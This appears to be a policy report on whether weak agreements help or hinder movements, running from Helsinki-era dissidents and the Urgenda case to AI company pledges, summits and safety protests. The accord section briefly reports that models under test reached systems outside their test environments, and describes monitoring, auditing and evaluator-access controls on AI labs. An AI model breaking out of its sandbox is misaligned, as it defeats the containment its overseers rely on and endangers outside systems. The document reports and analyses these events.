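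Charter 77 is only partial evidence that a weak agreement can strengthen a movement. Its signatories relied mainly on the two UN human rights covenants, which were binding treaties and had been in force in Czechoslovakia since March 1976. They cited the non-binding Helsinki Final Act mainly as further confirmation of those covenants. The Act may still have helped by prompting ratification, since the government had signed the covenants in 1968 but parliament ratified them only in November 1975, three months after Helsinki.

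The governments met in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978 and in Madrid from November 1980 to September 1983, according to a chronology from the US National Defense University. The Belgrade closing document did not mention human rights, although the chief American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, had named individual prisoners there, which made several allies uncomfortable. Other Western delegations joined in at Madrid.

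### What happened to the Helsinki groups

The Act seems to have protected dissidents for a short time. The National Security Archive notes unusually few arrests in 1975 and 1976, when Soviet leaders were worried about their relations with the West and with Western communist parties. By 1977 those relations were bringing fewer benefits, and the leadership decided to crack down. In 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Arrests rose sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983, the year the Madrid meeting ended. All the founding members of the Moscow group went to prison or into exile, and in September 1982 the three members who were still free closed it down.

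A 1985 American intelligence assessment, published by the National Security Archive (2016), concluded that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. The movement demobilized because activists were imprisoned, not because they felt reassured.

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and later relaxed controls on speech. In 1990 a Russian court annulled Orlov's conviction, partly because his letters had criticised officials for breaking specific points of international agreements. The agreements thus gave him a legal defence, but the court accepted it only 12 years after he was sent to the camp.

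### Did the Act bring down the regimes?

Most of the likely causes of the 1989 revolutions had little to do with human rights clauses. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and Gorbachev declined to use troops to keep Eastern European governments in power. In Poland the largest opposition force was Solidarity, a trade union of about ten million members that grew out of strikes that began over meat prices in 1980. Charter 77 had fewer than 2,000 signatories after 12 years.

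Albania's communist government was the only one in Europe that refused to take part in the Helsinki conference, yet communist rule collapsed there too, in 1990 and 1991. A country could therefore leave communism without having signed the Act. This does not prove that the Act was irrelevant, because Albanians had just watched their neighbours' governments fall.

Soviet dissent predated the Helsinki Final Act. In 1965, protesters in Moscow demanded that the state respect its own constitution, which also promised rights that the state did not honor. The Act gave activists a text that foreign governments had also signed and would meet to discuss. This seems to have allowed a few activists to spread their method to other Soviet republics within a year.

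The Act's clearest effect in Eastern Europe was probably on who was ready to lead when the governments weakened, and on what they asked for. The playwright Václav Havel, one of Charter 77's first three spokesmen, became president of Czechoslovakia in December 1989. Thomas's stronger claim, that the Act helped cause the collapse, is harder to establish because Gorbachev's decisions alone could explain the timing.

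### The spiral model

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink turned histories like these into a general theory in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), a study of 11 countries that included Czechoslovakia and Poland. Their "spiral model" has five phases:

1. **Repression.** A government abuses people, and activists get enough information out of the country to alert groups abroad.
2. **Denial.** The government rejects the criticism as interference in its internal affairs.
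3. **Tactical concessions.** To quieten critics or recover foreign aid, it makes cheap gestures, such as releasing a few prisoners or signing a declaration.
4. **Prescriptive status.** It ratifies treaties, changes its laws and stops disputing that the standard applies to it, although abuses continue.
5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Officials follow the rules as a matter of routine.

A symbolic agreement belongs in the third phase. The government makes the gesture insincerely, but critics then hold it to its words. It can no longer say that its treatment of prisoners is nobody else's business, so it has to argue with them about particular prisoners. Meanwhile, local activists use the little freedom they have gained to organise. By the time the government sees the danger, repression may do it more harm than further concessions would.

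The process can also stop or go backwards. A government may crush the local groups during the third phase, as the Soviet government did after 1977. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink warned that foreign attention may fade once the worst abuses decline, well before officials routinely follow the rules. So even under this optimistic theory, a movement may demobilize after a partial gain.

Because the model allows for reversals, almost any history can be made to fit it. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) reports that Guatemala, another of the 11 countries, had ratified all six of the main human rights treaties by 1992, yet abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. A supporter of the model could say that Guatemala was still in the fourth phase. To test the model, researchers need to know what usually happens after a government signs.

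### Human rights treaties

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui examined 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. The six UN treaties they studied are legally binding, and committees monitor them, but nobody can punish a government that breaks them. For each country and year, they used reports from the US State Department and Amnesty International to score murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment by the state on a five-point scale. They also counted the international non-governmental organisations that each country's citizens belonged to. They adjusted for wealth, population, trade, democracy and past repression.

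Governments that had ratified more treaties tended to be more repressive, and those whose citizens had more links to international organisations tended to be less so. The table gives the estimated chance that an otherwise average government practised widespread repression, the middle point on the scale:

| Type of government | Citizens' international links | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
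|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | None | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy | Strong | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy | None | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy | Strong | 14% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises" in human rights treaties. Governments ratify the treaties for show, and some may use the respectability they gain to cover worse abuses. But as more governments ratify, the standards gain authority everywhere, and activists use that authority to press governments to behave better.

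The evidence for the shield is weak. The link between treaties and repression was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year. They also acknowledge that some governments may have been growing more repressive anyway. The link with international organisations remained significant, although governments that let citizens join foreign organisations may be more tolerant in ways the researchers could not measure.

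The table also gives little evidence that promises help activists. Strong links were associated with a fall of 8 percentage points among autocracies that had ratified nothing and 9 points among those that had ratified everything. If a government's own promise made activists much more effective, the fall among full ratifiers should be clearly larger. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui would answer that the standards help activists even in countries that have not ratified. That is plausible, but the effect would not show up in this comparison.

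The political scientist Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) by asking where people would find it worthwhile to demand what a treaty promised. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012), she explains that citizens of stable democracies can demand rights but already enjoy most of them, while people in stable autocracies badly want rights but have little chance of winning them. The gains from a treaty should therefore come in countries between the two, where the political system is changing.

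To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a treaty's rights are worth 5 to a campaigner in a stable democracy and she has a 90 percent chance of securing them, so campaigning is worth 4.5. In a stable autocracy, the rights are worth 100 but she has only a 1 percent chance of securing them, so campaigning is worth 1. In a country in transition, the rights might be worth 80 and her chance might be 40 percent, so campaigning is worth 32.

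The Helsinki groups fit this only partly. They organised under stable autocracies, with little chance of success, but their members gained most after Gorbachev began to loosen political controls.

Simmons found human rights improvements in transitional countries. In detailed studies of torture in Chile and Israel and of women's rights in Japan and Colombia, she traced how activists used treaties. Courts are one of the main ways treaties take effect. She cites work by Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink linking specific treaty commitments to more human rights cases in domestic courts, and other research linking such cases to better treatment. Countries that had ratified the covenant on civil and political rights also wrote constitutions that resembled it more closely, which gave lawyers another text to use.

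Simmons also tested whether a treaty promise changes what people want from their government. She asked students, academics and other well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees, even if that made it harder to gather intelligence. A random half read that a treaty their country had ratified outlawed such abuse. In that half, 67 percent of the Americans and 50 percent of the Colombians said yes, compared with 56 and 37 percent in the other half.

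This is the opposite of Hagmann's result, in which a green nudge lowered support for a carbon tax. The difference may be that the nudge was an alternative to the tax, so people could feel that it had dealt with the problem, while the treaty was a reason to adopt the stricter rule. A voluntary pledge can be either, depending on whether people hear about it from a company that opposes a law or a campaigner who wants one.

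Simmons's later work with Richard Nielsen suggests that ratifying a human rights treaty does little to shield a government from criticism. They found almost no sign that governments gained aid, trade or investment by ratifying. The State Department ignored ratifications in 3,625 daily press briefings, and Amnesty International did not soften its criticism of governments that had ratified.

Critics in the journal *Humanity* accept much of this but question what it proves. *Beth Simmons's realism* points out that her statistics can show only correlation. *Simmons, social mobilization, and the civil rights movement* argues that if activists had not organised around a treaty, they might have done something else that worked as well or better.

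### The Urgenda case

Dutch campaigners turned an internationally agreed figure into a court order. In 2007 the UN's climate science panel published a scenario for limiting warming to 2°C in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent between 1990 and 2020. Governments repeatedly endorsed that range at their annual climate conferences, but no treaty bound the Netherlands to it. The Dutch government aimed for a 30 percent cut until 2011, then lowered its target to 20 percent as part of a European Union goal.

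According to IISD, a sustainability research institute, the Dutch environmental foundation Urgenda sued the state on behalf of 886 citizens. It won in the district court in 2015 and in the court of appeal in 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected the state's final appeal on 20 December 2019.

The court began with the European Convention on Human Rights, which is binding and which Dutch courts must apply, rather than simply enforcing the conference figure. The convention's protection of life and of private and family life obliges a state to act against serious known dangers, including long-term environmental ones. The Netherlands therefore had to do its share against climate change. The convention does not set the size of that share, so the judges looked at what scientists and governments widely agreed was necessary and found the range of 25 to 40 percent.

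The government had also failed to explain why a 20 percent cut was enough, after saying earlier that 30 percent was necessary to stay on a credible path. The court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent by the end of 2020. It answered the objection that judges were taking over a political decision by pointing out that 25 percent was the bottom of the range and that the government could decide how to make the cuts.

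The court order changed Dutch policy. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* reports that the government closed a coal plant more than four years early because of the 2018 ruling and doubled its green energy subsidies for 2020 to €4 billion to help reach the target. Emissions met the target in 2020, but the pandemic had reduced travel and industry that year, and emissions later rose above the limit again. An official forecast from just before the final ruling had already put the 2020 cut at about 23 percent.

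The Urgenda case is better evidence that a loose promise can gain legal force than that it can enlarge a movement, because a foundation and its lawyers did most of the work without needing a large crowd.

### What campaigners needed besides the promise

Campaigners in these cases had a published text. The Soviet press printed the Final Act in full, and Charter 77's signatories could cite the official gazette in which their government had published the covenants. They could have done little with a private understanding or a promise made only in speeches.

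These agreements also scheduled follow-up meetings. The Belgrade meeting gave Orlov's group and Charter 77 a deadline for collecting evidence. At the climate conferences, governments kept repeating the same range of emissions cuts, which helped persuade the Dutch judges that there was a consensus on it.

The complaint had to reach someone the government did not control. Urgenda could turn to independent courts. Soviet bloc dissidents had no independent courts or newspapers, so they relied on foreign journalists and governments, who could embarrass the authorities but usually could not free anyone.

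Finally, someone had to make it their job to cite the promise. The Moscow Helsinki Group, which did this for the human rights commitments in the Helsinki Accords, had 11 founding members. The target range of 25 to 40 percent for emissions cuts applied to developed countries generally, but it led to a court order in the Netherlands, where the Urgenda foundation spent years arguing for it.

All these examples come from places where people did use the promise, so they can't show how often promises with the same advantages go unused. Romania's government also signed the Final Act, with the same duty to publish and the same review dates. But when the writer Paul Goma collected signatures in 1977 for an appeal inspired by Charter 77, the police broke up his group within months, and he was in exile by the end of the year.

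## What have AI declarations and company pledges promised, and what has been done?

The Helsinki groups and Urgenda could each quote a right, a figure or a review date. Agreements on AI give campaigners less to quote. Governments and companies have signed six prominent ones since July 2023. None includes a penalty or funding for enforcement, so the table covers only who must act, by when, and who checks.

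| Agreement | Who must act | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | No date | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, in general terms | No date | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Safety frameworks due by February 2025 | Nobody |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Nearly 60 countries, in general terms | No date | Nobody |
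| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Governments, in general terms | No date | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No date at signing, but deadlines followed in December | An auditor that each company hires |

### Declarations by governments

The British government held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments including those of the United States and China declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but they did not commit to regulating any company or model.

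Regular meetings helped the Helsinki groups because governments had to discuss how far each had kept its commitments. The AI summits have not required that discussion, partly because each host has chosen a new theme. In Paris in February 2025, the theme was "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories noted the pledges companies had made in Seoul nine months earlier but did not examine whether the companies had kept them.

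Corporate Knights' opinion piece *Paris summit shows that progress on AI governance doesn't depend on U.S* welcomed the Paris statement, though non-binding, as a sign that governments wanted to keep AI in check. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States and preferred a less cautious approach than the EU's. Both governments accepted some bad publicity rather than sign a non-binding statement, so they presumably thought its words could matter later.

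In their New Delhi declaration a year later, governments stressed the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", as quoted by the news site MeriTalk. They were now recommending voluntary action, which they had relied on at Bletchley because they had nothing else ready. The United States endorsed the declaration, while its delegation promoted American AI exports and "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Several leading companies made a separate pledge at the summit, but it dealt with sharing statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

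Two meetings in mid-2026 produced proposals and discussion but no new safety commitments. At the G7 summit in June, AI company executives sat beside heads of government and proposed that the two sides share oversight through a common framework for setting standards. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, advised the leaders to accept only if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

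The United Nations also brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first report of a new international scientific panel to discuss. In the same months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, the Trump administration adopted a voluntary approach focused on security, and the EU postponed parts of its AI Act, a binding law. When heads of government met at the UN in September, some called for a slower race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed this in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but asked for practical solutions.

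### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden White House obtained the first major company pledges in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They would have their own staff and outsiders try to make new models misbehave before release, and would tell governments and each other what they learned about dangers. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and reward people who reported security flaws. They promised to help users recognise AI-generated material, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

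The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could have kept releasing new models that the pledge didn't cover. The White House changed this for the September signatories, whose pledge covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

The companies agreed to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Some rules followed in October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His staff were already drafting the order when they announced the pledges, so the pledges neither caused nor prevented it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had passed no law to replace it.

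### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the commitments' wording. One indicator is whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had itself published sufficient evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024, and 0 if it had not.

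The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that the leading developers set up, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This commitment had three indicators, so together the companies earned about 8 of a possible 48 points.

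A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and a company that describes its security in detail could help thieves. Some signatories also mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to guard. But other indicators are easy to satisfy. One requires only that the company advance AI safety research, which Anthropic and OpenAI were doing long before they signed. The average could therefore understate what companies did while overstating how much of it was due to the pledge.

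Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they did for each commitment, which would help show whether they had changed anything. Researchers studying Responsible Care could rely on emissions reports that the law required from members and non-members alike. No such law covered AI companies in 2024, so Wang and colleagues had to grade them on the evidence the companies chose to publish.

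Vague wording in pledges also helps companies that publish safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a safety report, and the first version was short. The 2023 pledge required a report for every significant public release. Google had labelled the model "experimental", and the pledge did not specify whether experimental releases counted.

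### The Seoul commitments and the promise to stop

In May 2024, at the second summit, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. The framework had to define the thresholds above which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

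That last clause is stronger than anything in the other five agreements because it describes a situation in which a company has to stop. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

Four more companies signed later, and by the spring of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Three of these can't be credited to Seoul, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the summit. Most of the other nine, including those from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, appeared in the weeks around the Paris deadline. This is the best evidence that an international AI pledge changed what companies did. The pledge was the only one of the six that had a deadline when it was signed.

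The frameworks were poor by the standards of other dangerous industries. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

Some companies have since weakened the promise to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, but the third version no longer committed the company to pausing alone. Its executives argued that stopping while less careful competitors carried on would not make anyone safer.

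The argument may be right, in which case individual companies' promises to pause were never likely to survive a close race, and only a rule that applies to all of them could work. Anthropic needed no one's permission to make the change, because governments had witnessed the Seoul commitments but had no power to enforce them.

California has since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. Under a law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may still weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Most of the leading companies already had such frameworks, which probably made the law easier to pass, so a voluntary measure seems to have prepared the way for a binding one. But the law omits the hardest part of the Seoul pledge,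 since it does not require developers to promise to stop if the risks are too high.

### The White House accord

The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September 2026, the day he signed the accord, he also ordered federal agencies to use the term. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the commitments of 2023 and 2024, did not sign the accord.

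Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure its models do not break into computer systems.
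2. **An internal checking team.** Separate staff test whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone else and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The clause on break-ins was a response to events of that summer, when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. The accord's design resembles how banks organise risk management. It is more concrete than the 2023 commitments, because an outsider can find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. But none of the four layers requires a company to stop training or withdraw a model if the auditor reports that the controls have failed.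 On that point the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and added one sentence about legislation, with no date: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Earlier that day, before signing, Trump had said he would not support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technological change had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation.

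Duball also notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump said at the signing that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise. Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leading members also include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The task force's main job is to keep the United States ahead in AI.

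The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine a company or order it to do anything. The trade commission is a partial exception because it can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it could in theory treat a broken public promise as deception. Such a case would be hard to win while companies promise only "robust" controls.

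The accord has become firmer since the signing. Task force officials met the six companies and set a deadline for hiring external auditors, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline is 31 December, and the companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

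This supplies the timing that the text had left open and gives outsiders something to check within weeks. But the companies are due to hire auditors before they have settled the standards the auditors will apply, so Wheeler's objection that the companies define their own oversight still holds, at least until January.

### Government safety institutes

National AI safety institutes are the most substantial thing to come out of the period of the first summit. They have staff and budgets, and they test models. Britain announced its institute a few days before the Bletchley summit and built it from a taskforce that had received £100 million in the spring of 2023. The United States announced its own at the summit, two days after Biden's executive order. Japan, South Korea and others followed, and at the Seoul summit governments agreed to link their institutes in a network.

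The British and American governments had planned their AI safety institutes before anyone signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the declaration did not create them. The summit probably influenced the timing, because a government about to host or attend a large meeting on AI safety wants something to announce there, and an institute is fairly inexpensive. The network of institutes is easier to credit to an agreement, since governments set it up through one.

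The institutes need companies' consent to test their unreleased models. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test they had run on an Anthropic model before its release. In the spring of 2026 the American body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in testing.

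The terms aren't always public, either. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for federal review of the most advanced models. Three months later the framework was still confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of advocacy groups, asked him to publish it. The government may be doing thorough work under the framework, but outsiders could not check.

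### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, 16 days after the accord, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

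This is a real change in conduct, and it is close to the accord's third layer. It came soon after the accord, but the accord can't have been the main reason, at least for Anthropic, which is unlikely to have negotiated such unusual access with METR in 16 days. Both companies had worked with outside evaluators for years and were under pressure after the break-ins, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. The accord may have encouraged them to finish the arrangements or to make them public.

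The other four signatories would be a better test of the accord's effect. If companies with less history of giving evaluators access have credible auditors by the end of December, the accord and its deadline will deserve some of the credit.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners work for the government, which can penalise the bank, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. An AI company can end its arrangement with evaluators, so their main protection is that the public would notice if they left.

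### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said the company wanted to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

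None of the agreements required the delay. The accord has no clause on pausing, and Anthropic had dropped the only promise that might have applied nine months earlier. Amodei had also been calling for slower development before he signed the accord. So there is no good evidence that the accord caused the delay, even though the delay came after it.

The delay also seems to have had little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because competitors and Anthropic's other research would continue.

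## Have summits and pledges weakened AI safety campaigning?

Campaigners have won few substantive changes on AI so far, so a movement that wound down now would leave most of its demands unmet. Since 2023, journalists, officials, company leaders and campaigners have debated whether summits and pledges make stronger measures more likely or take their place.

### Theatre, treaties and first steps

After the Paris summit in February 2025, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* urged governments to end the "pantomime of progress", meaning polite declarations and non-binding commitments. The article accused governments of neglect and expressed hope that the failure would be a wake-up call, but it did not claim that the declarations had calmed anyone. Edelman's argument depends on people thinking that leaders have dealt with the problem. The Paris statement, which the United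 States and Britain refused to sign, was unlikely to give them that impression.

PauseAI has campaigned for summits from the beginning. It argues that a pause has to be international because countries are racing each other just as companies are. Governments would have to meet to negotiate a treaty, so PauseAI says that "The only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit." It cites as precedents the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which banned or restricted several long-lasting poisons, including the pesticide DDT. However, manufacturers could find substitutes for most of those chemicals, and governments that see AI as a source of national power will find it harder to give up.

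These positions partly overlap. Transformer also wanted international agreements, and PauseAI also complained that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments. They disagree about how a weak summit affects the next one. It may keep governments in the habit of meeting until they are ready to negotiate, or it may lead them to think a declaration is enough.

The people involved in the White House accord were similarly split over it. Trump compared the one-page text to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Basu reported. If most people heard Sacks's claim that the companies were taking responsibility, worried voters had a reason to relax and legislators had a reason not to take up the subject. Amodei described the accord as only a start, which gave them no such reason.

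### From Bletchley to Paris

When PauseAI began in 2023, its main goal was to persuade one government to hold a summit on AI safety. The British government announced the Bletchley summit five weeks after the group's first protest, but the protest probably had little to do with it, because the group was tiny. Foot (2026) reports in a local London newspaper article, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only two people came to the British branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office that year.

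PauseAI kept campaigning even though getting its main wish so quickly gave it a good reason to relax. It held protests around the world on 21 October 2023 and called another at Bletchley Park for the day the summit opened. In May 2024 it protested again because some ministers were not planning to attend the Seoul summit, and it wanted them to go and start negotiating a treaty. Its members wanted a pause and could easily see they had not got one.

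Other campaigners responded to the company pledges in much the same way. When Biden announced the White House commitments in July 2023, Common Dreams (2023) reported that advocacy groups and experts applauded them while pressing Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. One expert called the pledges a "modest, but necessary, step". Three years later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Aguirre called Trump's executive order on reviewing advanced models an important step but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

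Governments' interest in safety did fall over this period, although the size of the summits is a poor guide to it:

| Summit | Who took part | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and about 100 invited guests | The whole subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Far fewer people than at Bletchley | The main subject, with new company commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 100 countries, with days of side events | One of five tracks |

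Semafor took the low attendance in Seoul as a sign of diminishing interest in safety. But Seoul was the only summit to set companies a deadline. The Paris summit was much larger but did much less. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers sidelined the scientists who produced a new international report on AI risks.

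It is hard to blame the Bletchley Declaration for governments talking less about the dangers of AI. Campos and Touzet point to an investment race that began in early 2025, when OpenAI announced a $500 billion data centre project and France committed $112 billion to AI at the Paris summit. Governments trying to attract such investment had a strong reason to avoid the subject, regardless of what they had signed in 2023.

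The format of the summits may have hurt campaigning more than the declarations did. At Bletchley, France offered to host the next major summit, which let it choose the subject. According to PauseAI, the French organiser, Anne Bouverot, compared worries about AI safety to fears about the Y2K bug. Campaigners had worked to win a forum but had no control over what was discussed there.

It is harder to tell whether campaigning itself shrank, because nobody seems to have published regular counts for 2024. In May of that year the economist Tyler Cowen declared the AI safety movement "dead", according to Semafor, although he thought the practical work of making AI safer had just begun. He argued that many former sceptics had become optimistic and that people now saw innovation as the best route to safety. His argument describes opinion among influential people and is weak evidence about the number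 of campaigners.

Later figures suggest that the movement did not die. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told Foot that the group had grown "pretty steadily" over its first three years. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a halt to smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public agrees to go ahead. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the time of the institute's October newsletter. A dip in 2024 could have gone unrecorded, but it would probably have been small, since the group started with two protesters.

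Summits have not been good at bringing in new supporters, either. Before the New Delhi summit, PauseAI petitioned governments to take safety seriously again. PauseAI Global's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026) reported 1,000 signatures as a milestone a few days before the opening. The superintelligence statement drew far more support, though it had Nobel laureates to promote it. Even so, a demand to halt a frightening technology seems to interest far more people than a demand for summits to focus on safety.

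### The campaign before the accord

Campaigning grew quickly in 2026, well before the White House accord. In February the Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million American advertising drive for regulation, which Combs (2026) called a blitz in *'Protect what's human'*. Money for organisers was evidently harder to find than money for advertising. The drive cost roughly 60 times the annual budget of PauseAI UK, which was about £100,000, and early in the year that group had funding only until the end of June. A reader replying to an appeal by PauseAI, the international organisation, also referred to money that would last only until October.

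ControlAI found it easier to reach people through other people's audiences. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million.

On 28 February, PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever held specifically on AI. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account of the march, put the crowd in the thousands. The lower figure is more believable, since organisers rarely undercount their own marches.

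The marchers demanded that the heads of the leading companies publicly back a pause. Seven months later, those executives partly met this demand, so the autumn is a useful test of what happens when a movement's targets start to agree with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 AI company employees ask the US government to help develop ways to pace AI |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigns with a warning about AI's threat to humanity |
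| 12 September | The heads of four leading AI developers endorse slower development |
| 15–17 September | Protesters gather at Downing Street and in San Francisco |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| By 13 October | Team Human launches its petition |
| 16 October | Politico publishes a draft AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
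| 14 and 21 November, 5 December | Campaigners march |

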